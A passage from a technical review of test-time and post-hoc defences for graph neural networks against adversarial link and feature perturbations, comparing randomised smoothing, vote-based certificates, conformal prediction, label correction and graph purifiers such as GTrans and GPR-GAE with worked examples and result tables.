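where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are cautious estimates of the two highest class shares and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The random attack in the RobustCRF experiments moves a single Cora paper's features by about 19. A smoothed model might withstand that attack perfectly well, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction, but the certificate says nothing about changes of that size.

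Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million samples in their GNN experiments, and certifying all of Cora-ML's test nodes took just under 25 minutes, or about half a second per node.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the noise. In their feature experiments on Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues found that clean accuracy differed by at most 2% between noise levels. The loss is much larger when the noise adds many links. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *AuditVotes* that clean accuracy falls below 50% at $p_+=0.1$. They call this noise level modest, but on Cora-ML it adds nearly 300 false links for each paper in the dataset.

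The certificate holds however the classifier was trained, but a classifier trained only on clean graphs may vote inconsistently on noisy ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy graphs, so their published results come from both noisy training and voting. A defender can still smooth a finished model and get valid certificates, though probably for fewer nodes.

### Repairing the random copies

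Lai and colleagues keep the heavy noise, which large budgets require, and try to undo its damage before the votes come in. Their method, AuditVotes, adds two steps to ordinary smoothing:

1. After drawing a random copy, rewire it by removing and adding links according to how similar the nodes' features are.
2. Run the classifier, and discard the vote if its confidence is low.

The first step doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the bound holds for any classifier, and the rewiring and the original classifier together count as one. The second step needed a new proof, which Lai and colleagues provide. One version of the rewiring uses a Jaccard filter and needs no training, while the other two use small trained models.

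On CiteSeer, with a budget of 20 added links, the best version has a certified accuracy of 72.6%. Ordinary smoothing reaches 14.7%, the same as its clean accuracy, so every node it classified correctly was also certified. However, that accuracy is slightly worse than random guessing among six classes. Ordinary smoothing most likely gave almost every node the same class, which makes its predictions very stable but useless for classification. Rewiring alone raised clean accuracy to 70.9%, and the whole method added less than 1% to the running time.

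These tests are inductive, so memorising test nodes can't explain the gain. But the rewiring uses only features, which the attacker is assumed unable to change because the attack budget covers only links. Part of the certified accuracy probably comes from relying on these features instead of the original links.

### Is RobustCRF a better form of smoothing?

Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that under randomised smoothing, decision regions can shrink or drift as the noise grows, and that the smoothed classifier becomes too constant, which causes a huge drop in accuracy. The CiteSeer result looks like a clear case of the second problem. The criticism is much weaker at low noise, where the differences on Cora-ML are at most 2%.

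Abbahaddou and colleagues also claim that RobustCRF generalises smoothing, since the CRF update can become a plain average over random copies when the original prediction is given no weight. They argue that ignoring the original prediction ruins clean accuracy, and that RobustCRF avoids this by keeping it.

Their own results make this explanation doubtful. With the published settings for links on Cora, the original prediction has only 16% of the weight, yet clean accuracy is no lower than the undefended GCN's, so removing that 16% is unlikely to cause a collapse. The type and amount of noise seem to matter far more than whether the original prediction is included.

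RobustCRF's claim to generality holds for its formula, with some qualifications. RobustCRF averages the classifier's outputs, while Bojchevski and colleagues count votes, and the two methods can give different predictions. If three copies give a class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 in a two-class problem, the class wins the vote by two to one but has an average of only 0.37. RobustCRF's published sampler also flips links and non-links with equal probability, so it lacks the scheme that makes smoothing workable on sparse graphs. The sampler could be replaced, but Abbahaddou and colleagues tested RobustCRF with the published version.

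More importantly, RobustCRF offers no certificate, and one would be hard to obtain with the published settings. If all five copies agree, the 99% lower limit on the vote share is $0.01^{1/5}$, or about 40%. Because this is below one half, five votes can't certify a prediction against even the smallest attack. Using the same 31 classifier runs for a single round of 30 copies would raise the limit to 86%, just short of the 87.5% in the first example. RobustCRF needs much less computation than certified smoothing, largely because it isn't designed to prove anything about its predictions.

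### Dividing the graph and counting votes

A defender can also get a certificate without random noise by dividing the links among many subgraphs and counting the classifier's prediction on each as one vote. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a hash function to turn the names of a link's two nodes into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, which determines which of $T$ subgraphs receives the link. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features.

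An added or deleted link changes just one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up and reduces the gap between them by two. If the classes have $c_a$ and $c_b$ votes, the prediction therefore survives up to

$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{c_a-c_b}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the method breaks ties. With 30 subgraphs and a vote of 24 to 4, the attacker can change nine links or more without any effect. The guarantee is deterministic, meaning that it holds with certainty and not just with 99% confidence.

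An attacker who injects a new node with hundreds of links could still reach hundreds of subgraphs. Li and Wang therefore propose a second version, which treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. An injected node can then influence other nodes' predictions in only one subgraph, however many links it has.

Li and Wang's results look far better than those of randomised smoothing. They report a certified accuracy of about 70% on node classification with an attack budget of 200 changes. Testing on Cora-ML took 7.35 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a plain GCN and 1,658 seconds for Bi-RS, a randomised-smoothing defence against injected nodes.

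However, a budget of 200 requires at least 400 subgraphs, since $M$ can't exceed half the number of votes. (The paper gives defaults of 30 for node classification and 300 for classifying whole graphs, which seems to be the wrong way round.) Cora-ML has 8,416 links, so each of 400 subgraphs would contain about 21. A Cora-ML paper with six links would have none in at least 394 of them. In those subgraphs, the GCN's only input is that paper's own words, so it makes the same prediction every time.

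At this budget on Cora-ML, the vote therefore relies almost entirely on features. Deleting every link would give almost the same predictions, and no change to the links could then affect them, so the most informative baseline would be the same classifier without any links. The method makes more use of the graph on Amazon2M, a network of 2.4 million products with about 50 links each. With 80 subgraphs, a typical product has at least one link in nearly half of them. On this dataset, the method reduces accuracy from 72% to 68% and increases test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds, and its certified budget can't exceed 40.

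Li and Wang also claim that the guarantee covers arbitrary changes to features. Their proof uses the fact that a node without links can't influence other nodes. But every subgraph contains the target node's own features, so changing those can change every vote. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker doesn't change the target's features. This is a serious gap because one of the paper's main examples is a fake account that edits its own profile to avoid detection, and because the method relies most on the target's features when the certified budget is large.

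The theorem applies to any trained GNN, so the vote can work as a post-hoc defence. In their main experiments, however, Li and Wang trained the GNN on both subgraphs and the full graph, which they found improved certified accuracy, especially on large datasets. They warn that the guarantee may be weaker for a poisoned model, such as a compromised one from the internet, because poisoning can narrow the gap between the top two classes.

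### Returning a set of classes

Robust conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction returns a set of plausible classes for each node and guarantees that the set contains the true class with, say, 90% probability. The defender holds out some labelled nodes and finds a score threshold that the true class reaches on about 90% of them. For a new node, the set includes every class whose score reaches that threshold. The guarantee holds on average over nodes, provided the new and labelled nodes are statistically interchangeable.

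An attack breaks this condition by lowering the true class's score. The robust version therefore calculates the highest score each class could have had before the attack, and includes the class if that score reaches the threshold. If the score is the smoothed vote share, the bound from randomised smoothing gives this maximum.

For example, suppose the threshold is 50% of the votes, each entry flips with probability 0.2, and the attacker may change one entry. A class with 12.5% of the votes on the received graph could have had up to 50% on the clean one, so the robust set includes every class with at least 12.5%. If four classes have 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the votes, the ordinary set contains only the first, while the robust set contains the first two.

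The guarantee therefore requires larger, less informative prediction sets. A library could pass a paper with two possible topics to a person, but an automatic filter that needs one answer gains little. The method is post-hoc because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but setting the threshold requires labelled data, which someone who downloads a model may not have. If the score comes from smoothing, the classifier may again need training with noise to keep the sets small.

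### Correcting the predicted labels

Bayesian label transition treats the classifier's predictions as noisy observations of hidden true labels. The basic method, described in *Deperturbation of Online Social Networks via Bayesian Label Transition* (2020), learns a $K\times K$ matrix that relates the hidden labels to the noisy ones, where $K$ is the number of classes. It then uses this matrix to infer each node's most likely true label.

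In a two-class example, the classifier labels 30% of class A nodes and 90% of class B nodes as B. If both classes are equally common, a node labelled B has a probability of $0.3/(0.3+0.9)=25\%$ of belonging to class A, so the label stays. The matrix of these rates treats all nodes with the same label alike, so the correction needs other evidence about each node to pick out the few that an attacker has targeted.

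Zhuang and Al Hasan (2022), in *Robust Node Classification on Graphs*, get some of that evidence from the node's neighbours. Their method, LInDT, combines label transition with label propagation, which spreads labels along links. In the example, if four out of five neighbours belong to class A, one might start with a probability of 0.8 for A. The probability of A after seeing the label B is then

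$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.9}\approx57\%$$

and the label changes to A. LInDT also uses an asymmetric Dirichlet prior, a starting distribution over class probabilities that can favour some classes over others.

Zhuang and Al Hasan report improvements on five graphs under three kinds of link perturbation. Unlike a certificate, these experimental results don't guarantee any limit on what a new attack could do. The method also depends on links that the attacker may have altered, because false neighbours contribute false labels. *Enhancing the Resilience of Graph Neural Networks to Topological Perturbations* (2024) adds that LInDT is less effective on sparse graphs, where a node has few neighbours to learn from. Most nodes in the citation graphs have few neighbours.

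Label transition is post-hoc only if the corrected labels are the final output. Retraining the classifier on them changes its weights and makes the method a form of self-training on the graph the attacker altered.

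## Can the attacked graph be repaired before the model reads it?

Purification estimates which links or features the attacker changed, removes or weakens them, and passes the repaired graph to the unchanged classifier. Voting and label correction act later, on the outputs of a classifier that has already combined information from the attacker's false links and the true ones.

*Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which repairing the graph helps and adjusting the classifier can't. Two nodes of different classes have pooled features of 0.45 and 0.53. The attacker adds a link that lowers the second value to 0.45. Because the values are now the same, a simple network that pools first and classifies afterwards can't give the nodes different classes, whatever its later weights. Deleting the added link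 makes the nodes distinguishable again.

An adversarial link is hard to find among thousands of genuine ones. The earliest purifiers use a fixed rule. Later ones learn from attacks on a GCN, from the classifier's hidden vectors, or from graphs that the defender has damaged at random.

### Deleting links between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, introduced the Jaccard filter after examining several attacks on GCNs. The attacks mostly added links, and they tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. The filter therefore scores each link by how many words its two papers have in common:

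$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that both papers contain, while $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words that only one of them contains. The filter deletes every link whose score is below a threshold.

In one example, Nettack attacks paper 200 in Cora-ML, which has three links. The attack removes its link to paper 1582, which has a similarity of 0.113 to paper 200, and adds links to papers 1762 and 350, which share no words with paper 200. A similarity filter would remove both added links, even with a very low threshold, but it couldn't restore the deleted one.

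Genuine links also have low scores. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, score only 4/36, or 0.111. The threshold therefore has to be low, and Lee and Park set it to 0.01 in their tests. One shared word is then enough to keep a link unless the two papers contain more than 100 different words between them, so the filter removes little except links between papers that share no words.

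*Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) calls both of Wu's observations generally accepted. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the first, that attacks mostly add links, also holds for attacks designed against particular defences. The second, that the added links join papers with few or no words in common, is less dependable, since an attacker who knows about the filter can link papers that share some words but belong to different classes.

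### Keeping a low-rank approximation

SVD filtering ignores the features and looks for links that don't fit the overall pattern of the graph. The singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

$$A=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of pattern $i$. Large values usually belong to broad structures such as groups of densely linked papers. According to *DeepRobust* (2020), a paper on a software library of attacks and defences, Nettack mainly changes the small singular values. SVD-GCN therefore keeps only the largest ones and rebuilds the matrix from them.

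In a graph of two groups of four nodes, where every node is linked to itself and to the rest of its group, the adjacency matrix has two singular values of 4 and the rest are zero. A false link between the groups changes the two large values to 4.30 and 3.79 and creates two small ones, 0.79 and 0.70. If the defender keeps only the two largest, the false link's weight falls from 1 to 0.45, while the true links between different nodes stay within about 2% of their original weight. In groups of twenty, the false link's weight would fall to about 0.10.

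As a side effect, the repair in the small example also gives each end of the false link a weak link, with a weight of 0.18, to each of the other three nodes in the opposite group. More importantly, the filter also weakens genuine citations between two research fields, because they look just like the false link. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports that SVD filtering does not always perform well on clean graphs. In Lee and Park's tests, the filtering lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points on CiteSeer and 4.4 on PubMed.

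The rebuilt matrix also has a value for nearly every pair of nodes. The full OGB-arXiv graph requires 28.7 billion entries, about 115 GB at four bytes each, and Lee and Park's 80 GB graphics card ran out of memory.

### Detectors trained on attacks

GOOD-AT (2024) replaces the fixed rule with small neural networks that learn to recognise false links. Lee and Park describe its procedure as follows:

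1. Attack a trained GCN with PGD to produce examples of false links.
2. Describe each link by the features of its two nodes and the class scores that the GCN gives them.
3. Train 20 detectors, each on the results of different attacks, to separate false links from genuine ones.
4. At prediction time, delete a link if any of the detectors gives it a score above 0.1.

The fourth step makes the method sensitive, but the detectors' mistakes add up. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine links, and the mistakes were independent, together they would delete 18% of those links. Real detectors probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure should be lower. In Lee and Park's tests, GOOD-AT's clean accuracy is still 3.4 points below an undefended GCN's on CiteSeer and 2.1 points below on PubMed.

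GOOD-AT also depends on the attack used to generate its training examples. That attack is PGD on links, so training runs out of memory on OGB-arXiv, as SVD filtering does.

### Optimising the graph against a substitute loss

GTrans, the method of Jin and colleagues, has no separate detector. It treats the received graph as something to optimise while the classifier's weights stay fixed:

$$\min_{\Delta_A,\,\Delta_X}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A\oplus\Delta_A,\;X+\Delta_X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum\Delta_A\le B$$

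Here $\Delta_A$ marks the links to flip, $\Delta_X$ is the change to the features, and $B$ limits the number of flips. The search over links is PGD with the sign reversed, since the defender changes the graph to lower a loss rather than raise one as the attacker does. Jin and colleagues save memory by considering only links already in the graph, so in practice GTrans only deletes links.

The ideal loss would be the classification error on the test nodes, which requires their labels. GTrans replaces it with a self-supervised loss, meaning one that needs no labels:

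$$\mathcal{L}_s=\sum_i\big(1-\cos(\hat z_i,z_i)\big)-\sum_i\big(1-\cos(\tilde z_i,z_i)\big)$$

The vector $z_i$ is node $i$'s representation in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The vectors $\hat z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ are the same node's representations after links are randomly deleted and after features are shuffled among the nodes, respectively. Minimising the loss keeps each node's representation stable when links disappear and makes it differ from the one produced by shuffled features. Without the second term, the optimiser could minimise the first by making all the representations identical.

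Jin and colleagues prove when such a substitute works. Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the true classification loss, $\rho$ the correlation between the gradients of the two losses, $\epsilon$ the step size and $M$ a bound on the curvature of $\mathcal{L}_c$. One step down the substitute loss then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_c(G-\epsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}_s)\le\mathcal{L}_c(G)-\epsilon\rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_c\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_s\|+\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}M\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_s\|^2$$

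If $\rho$ is positive, the middle term outweighs the last one for small enough steps, so the true loss falls. For example, with both gradients of length 1, a correlation of 0.2 and $M=10$, any step below 0.04 lowers the true loss, and a step of 0.02 lowers it by at least 0.002.

The defender can't compute $\rho$ without the labels, so the theorem gives the condition a good substitute must meet but doesn't show that this one meets it. Jin and colleagues computed $\rho$ on a Cora test graph whose labels they knew, and the test loss generally fell when $\rho$ was positive. They also prove that the first term roughly encourages each class to form a compact cluster, provided that randomly deleting links doesn't change the class a node appears to belong to, which may not hold under a heavy attack.

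The node used in earlier sections has the value 0.8 and true neighbours at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. With one false neighbour at 0.1, its average score is 0.62. Deleting the false link changes the score by 0.13, while deleting any true link changes it by at most 0.07, so stability identifies the false link. With three such neighbours, the score is 0.471. Deleting one of them changes the score by only 0.062, less than the 0.071 from deleting the true neighbour at 0.9, so stability alone no longer identifies the false links.

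#### What GTrans removed

Jin and colleagues tested GTrans on OGB-arXiv against the PRBCD attack. They combined the self-supervised loss with the classification loss on the labelled training nodes, and let GTrans change up to 30% as many links as the original graph had. The next table shows the effect of each loss separately. Its columns give the number of links the attacker changed, as a percentage of all links.

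| Defence | 5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 57.5% | 38.0% | 19.6% |
| Jaccard filter | 65.0% | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| GTrans, self-supervised loss only | 62.4% | 57.9% | 52.6% |
| GTrans, known labels only | 65.5% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| GTrans, both | 66.3% | 64.4% | 63.0% |

Under the heaviest attack, GTrans raises accuracy by 43 points, and the known labels alone account for 42 of them. The self-supervised loss does help on its own, but it does worse than the Jaccard filter at every attack strength. (Jin and colleagues chose the filter's threshold using labelled nodes, so the filter had some help from labels too.)

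The known labels were available because the setting was transductive, and the training nodes make up 54% of OGB-arXiv. A defender in this setting could simply have restored the stored training graph. For a new graph with no labels, the row for the self-supervised loss applies.

Jin and colleagues also counted the links that GTrans deleted after a 20% attack. It removed 77% of the false links and 21% of the genuine ones. The graph has five times as many genuine links as false ones, so 57% of the links GTrans deleted were genuine. The Jaccard filter's deletions were 66% genuine links.

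GTrans raised accuracy without reconstructing the clean graph, because the classifier doesn't need every citation. The share of links that join nodes of the same class fell from 0.654 in the clean graph to 0.548 after the attack, then rose to 0.689 after GTrans. The repaired graph is therefore more homophilic than the clean graph, which makes its nodes easier to classify.

### A network trained to restore damaged graphs

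Lee and Park's GPR-GAE is a graph auto-encoder, a network that turns each node into a vector and predicts from the vectors which nodes should be linked. *DefenseVGAE* had already applied an auto-encoder to attacked graphs in 2020. Lee and Park object to the usual design mainly because its layers average neighbouring nodes, which hides evidence of the attack.

Suppose a false link joins two nodes with values of 0.8 and 0.1, and neither has any other link. A GCN layer without learned weights averages each node with its neighbour, giving 0.45 for both. Because the values are now identical, an auto-encoder would predict that the nodes should be linked. A layer that subtracts the neighbour's value instead gives 0.7 and −0.7, which makes the mismatch easy to detect.

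#### Filters that can subtract

GPR-GAE learns when to add and when to subtract. It uses eight filters of the kind found in GPRGNN:

$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\,S^m XW,\qquad k=0,\dots,7$$

The matrix $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-links, so $S^m$ carries information over $m$ hops. The learned coefficient $\gamma_{k,m}$ can be negative, so one filter might emphasise nodes two hops away and suppress the node itself, while another takes in the whole neighbourhood up to seven hops. GPR-GAE concatenates the eight results into 1,024 numbers per node.

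To score a link, the method joins the vectors of the two nodes and passes them through a small network that returns a number between 0 and 1. The order of the nodes affects the result, so the method scores the link in both directions and takes the average.

In Lee and Park's ablation tests on CiteSeer, replacing the filters with a two-layer GCN made the purifier perform poorly, especially under attack. This supports their explanation, although a two-layer GCN also uses information from only two hops away.

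#### Training on random damage

GPR-GAE learns from a clean graph and needs no class labels or examples of attacks. In each of its 2,000 training rounds, Lee and Park damage the graph in three ways:

1. Add random false links, one and a half times as many as the graph already has.
2. Delete 20% of the genuine links and 20% of the false ones.
3. Give each remaining link a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

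A graph that began with 100 links now has 80 genuine links and 120 false ones. The network has to give high scores to all the genuine links, including the deleted ones, and low scores to the false ones. With $s_{uv}$ as the score of a link, $E$ as the genuine links and $F$ as the false ones, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\log(1-s_{uv})+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(u,v)\in F}\log s_{uv}$$

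A second, smaller loss penalises differences between the two directions of a link. (The formula may contain a misprint. As written, the loss pushes hardest on links whose scores are already nearly right. The usual cross-entropy, which has $-\log s_{uv}$ for genuine links, pushes hardest on those that are wrong.)

Heavy random damage covers far more altered graphs than a single attack method would and takes almost no computation to generate. Training the purifier on it also avoids the conflict between accuracy and robustness in adversarial training, because the purifier doesn't predict classes. The risk is that an attacker chooses links far more carefully than a random generator does.

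#### The repeated update

At prediction time, GPR-GAE scores the links of the received graph, changes their weights, and repeats the process on the result:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+\alpha\big(h(A^{(t)},X)-A^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the trained purifier and $\alpha$ the step size. Lee and Park use $\alpha=1$, so each round replaces the old weights with the new scores. The process stops when the change is at most a thousandth of the size of the current matrix, or after five rounds. The classifier then receives the final weights without rounding, so a suspicious link can keep a small influence.

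The estimate of GPR-GAE's computation includes only links in the received graph, which implies that the method can weaken a false link but cannot restore a deleted one. This is a modest limitation against attacks that mostly add links.

Repetition helps because the first round weakens the most obvious false links, which gives the filters cleaner neighbourhoods in the second. Lee and Park found that classification accuracy on attacked Cora improved over the rounds. In the CiteSeer ablation, a single round with a fixed cut-off was more accurate than the full method on the clean graph but lost much more accuracy under attack.

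### Convergence and recovery

Lee and Park prove that the repeated update settles down if the purifier is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two graphs in the relevant region closer together:

$$\|h(A_1,X)-h(A_2,X)\|\le L\,\|A_1-A_2\|,\qquad L<1$$

With a step size of 1, each round multiplies the distance to the final result by at most $L$. A smaller step size $\alpha$ raises this bound to $1-\alpha(1-L)$, which is still below 1.

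To estimate $L$, they added random links to each test graph, compared 100 pairs of the resulting graphs, and took the largest ratio. The estimates run from 0.28 on CiteSeer to 0.46 on Cora-ML. On Cora-ML, the distance left after five rounds is therefore at most

$$0.46^5\approx0.02$$

or 2% of the initial distance. With $\alpha=0.5$, the factor would be 0.73 and about 21% would remain.

These figures suggest that the five-round limit often ends the process before the stopping rule does. At a factor of 0.46, the fifth update can still be about 4.5% as large as the first. The first update would then have to be less than about 2.3% of the size of the matrix for the fifth to meet the threshold of one thousandth, although actual convergence may be faster than this bound.

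The estimates also use the largest ratio among 100 random pairs, which can only underestimate the true maximum. An attacker may find graphs on which the purifier behaves much worse.

A purifier can converge perfectly without recovering the clean graph. Suppose it updates the weight $w$ of a false link by the rule $0.46w+0.27$. Starting from 1, the weight becomes 0.73, 0.61, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.51. After five rounds, it has covered 98% of the distance to its limit of 0.5, but the correct value is 0. A purifier that set every link's weight to zero would converge in one round, but the classifier would have no links left to use.

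A short calculation shows what recovery would need. If $A^*$ is the final result and $A$ the clean graph, then

$$\|A^*-A\|\le\frac{\|h(A,X)-A\|}{1-L}$$

The numerator is the purifier's error on the clean graph. With $L=0.46$, the final result can differ from the clean graph by up to 1.85 times that error. Recovery is exact only if the purifier leaves the clean graph unchanged. Training encourages this for the training graph, but the test graph contains new nodes.

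A contraction also has only one final result in a given region, so the purifier can't leave two slightly different graphs there unchanged, even if both could be genuine, for example because one has an extra real citation. The theorem therefore guarantees stability but not useful repair, which has to be shown by measuring accuracy.

### Results under transfer attacks

Lee and Park compared the purifiers by attacking an undefended GCN with PRBCD and giving the same altered graphs to every defence. The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the clean graph and at two attack budgets. The budgets are relative to the number of links the attacked nodes have, not to all links in the graph.

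| Graph | Attack budget | None (GCN) | Jaccard | SVD | GOOD-AT | GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | clean | 71.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| CiteSeer | 0.25 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 68.7 |
| CiteSeer | 0.5 | 25.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| PubMed | clean | 75.1 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| PubMed | 0.25 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| PubMed | 0.5 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
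| OGB-arXiv | clean | 70.8 | 67.6 | out of memory | out of memory | 69.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.25 | 43.1 | 43.9 | out of memory | out of memory | 49.2 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 42.3 |

On PubMed at the larger budget, the attack lowers the undefended GCN's accuracy by 51 points. GPR-GAE recovers 94% of that loss without lowering clean accuracy. GOOD-AT recovers 88%, SVD 73% and Jaccard 23%. These gains are far larger than any RobustCRF achieved, although its tests used much weaker attacks.

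GPR-GAE's advantage over GOOD-AT depends on the graph. At the larger budget, it is 3.1 points on PubMed and 9.8 on CiteSeer. The table has no standard deviations, so the PubMed difference is harder to judge, but the CiteSeer difference is probably too large to be chance.

The results on OGB-arXiv are much less encouraging. GPR-GAE raises accuracy from 33.1% to 42.3%, recovering only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the attack, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Lee and Park emphasise that the method scales to this graph but don't examine why it recovers so little. One possible reason is that this graph is less homophilic than PubMed, so false links stand out less. Training may also have been too short. Each round used only 1% of the links, so over 2,000 rounds the purifier trained on each genuine link about twenty times, compared with 2,000 times on the smaller graphs.

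On OGB-arXiv, the Jaccard filter gains only 1.9 points at the larger budget in Lee and Park's test, but nearly 40 under the heaviest attack in Jin and colleagues' tests. The attacks and data settings differ, but the threshold probably matters too. Both papers had to adapt the filter because this graph's features are not lists of words. Lee and Park used a fixed cosine threshold of 0.4, while Jin and colleagues tuned theirs on labelled nodes and deleted 37% of the attacked graph's links. Linked papers in Jin and colleagues' attacked graph had an average feature similarity of 0.81, so a cut-off at 0.4 should remove very few links, although that would leave the 3.2-point loss of clean accuracy in Lee and Park's test unexplained. Lee and Park's table may therefore understate what a well-tuned filter can do.

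The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the purifiers. Lee and Park also tested GPR-GAE against an attacker who knew its full design, and report that it still outperformed adversarial training.

### Purifiers for poisoned graphs

GPR-GAE assumes that its training graph is clean. If an attacker has already poisoned that graph, the training loss treats the attacker's links as genuine, so the purifier learns to preserve them.

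Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, address this case with ProGAP. They train a detector on a graph they have attacked with PGD, then use it on other graphs. The detector combines a GCN score with the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features.

ProGAP adapts its trained detector to a new graph by learning two short vectors, called prompts, while keeping the detector's weights fixed. It adds one prompt to the features of nodes in poorly connected neighbourhoods and the other to those in neighbourhoods with dissimilar links, since attackers tend to target such nodes. It then deletes links with low scores. However, ProGAP learns the prompts together with a new classification layer, using the available labels and some predicted ones. It therefore isn't a post-hoc defence in the sense used here, which requires leaving the trained classifier unchanged.

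ProGAP's main tests use poisoning attacks that change 25% or 50% of the links. On CiteSeer under the stronger version of Metattack, accuracy is 41.2% for an undefended GCN, 48.7% with Jaccard, 52.0% with SVD, 65.0% with GPR-GAE and 69.7% with a ProGAP detector trained on PubMed. Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP has the best result in 22 of 28 settings, which is 22 of the 24 with an attack and none of the four without one. However, this count compares the best of three ProGAP versions with a single version of each rival.

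Their table also seems to contain copying errors. The version trained on the Computers graph has the same result, 73.97 ± 1.12, on Cora under one attack and on CiteSeer under another. On CiteSeer, this would exceed ProGAP's clean accuracy. Another result is repeated for Cora-ML and PubMed. The other two versions still lead in both doubtful settings, so the count of 22 does not change.

In these tests, GPR-GAE's clean accuracy on CiteSeer is 65.2%, eight points below the undefended GCN, whereas Lee and Park found a difference of only 0.3 points. Its accuracy stays between 64.7% and 65.6% under all six attacks, even though they change the links heavily, which suggests that the classifier barely uses them. The poisoning set-up or the way Xue and colleagues ran the method could explain these results, so their comparison is weak evidence of how well GPR-GAE works as a defence at prediction time.

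ProGAP is also faster on a new graph. Xue and colleagues report a total of 10.1 seconds on PubMed, compared with 53.5 for GPR-GAE and 169.5 for SVD. ProGAP saves time by reusing its detector, and the 10.1 seconds apparently exclude the time spent training it.

Ma and colleagues returned to a fixed rule in March 2026 but gave it better features. Their filter uses a language model to turn each node's text into a vector, and deletes the link between two nodes if the cosine similarity of their vectors is too low. Two papers on the same subject can then count as similar even if they use different words.

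They tested this filter only against poisoning. One of their systems, TAPE, has a language model write explanations and tentative labels for each paper, then fine-tunes a smaller model on the texts. Under Metattack on PubMed, filtering raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2%, above the 93.1% it reached on the clean graph without a filter. On Cora, filtering lowered the same system's accuracy from 78.0% to 77.9%.

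A result above clean accuracy means that the filter also deleted genuine links that had been misleading the classifier, as GTrans apparently did. TAPE's vectors already contain much information about each paper's class, so deleting dissimilar pairs comes close to deleting links between papers the language model would classify differently. The rule could also be applied before an already trained GNN, provided the GNN was trained on the same kind of features.

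The threshold still has to suit the graph. Ma and colleagues found that more homophilic graphs typically need a lower threshold. A defender without labels would have to estimate homophily from the classifier's predictions, which the attack may have changed.

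## Do these defences work with any trained model?

Most of the defences in the last three sections run on almost any trained model, but far fewer experiments show that they help models other than a GCN. Most of the defences also need new settings, or a new purifier, for each graph. Abbahaddou and colleagues call RobustCRF "model-agnostic" because it leaves the trained classifier unchanged and so should suit any classifier. The term can mean that a method runs on any model, that it makes any model more robust, or that it does so with the same settings everywhere.

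### What each defence requires

| Defence | What it needs from a classifier | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | predicted classes | nothing |
| RobustCRF | output scores | nothing |
| Jaccard filter | nothing | node features |
| SVD filter | nothing | nothing |
| GPR-GAE | nothing | a clean graph of the same kind, to train the purifier |
| GOOD-AT | gradients and scores of a GCN | a clean graph, to generate example attacks |
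| GTrans | gradients and the vectors of the second-to-last layer | labels of the training nodes, in the tests against attacks |

RobustCRF and randomised smoothing need only the model's outputs, but the defender must be able to submit many altered versions of the whole graph. An online service that stores the graph and returns only the class of a requested node would not allow this. The purifiers would not work with such a service either, unless its operator ran them.

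GPR-GAE gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, so it also requires a classifier that accepts weighted links. If the classifier accepts only a list of links, the defender also has to set a minimum weight for keeping a link.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that many defences depend on particular properties of false links, which an informed attacker can avoid. Their method, GOOD-AT, instead trains detectors on attacks against a GCN. According to Lee and Park's description, that GCN doesn't have to be the model being protected, so a defender could train the detectors on one model and use them to protect another.

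Some test-time methods do not run on every model. Tent, for example, adjusts a trained model's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden values. Jin and colleagues compared GTrans with Tent, but could not apply Tent to their GPRGNN because it has no such layers.

### RobustCRF on other models

Abbahaddou and colleagues added RobustCRF to three models that already had a defence: RobustGCN, GCORN and NoisyGCN (the GCN version of NoisyGNN). All three are closely related to the GCN. The table shows how much RobustCRF changed each model's accuracy, in percentage points, under each attack on the features.

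| Model | Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
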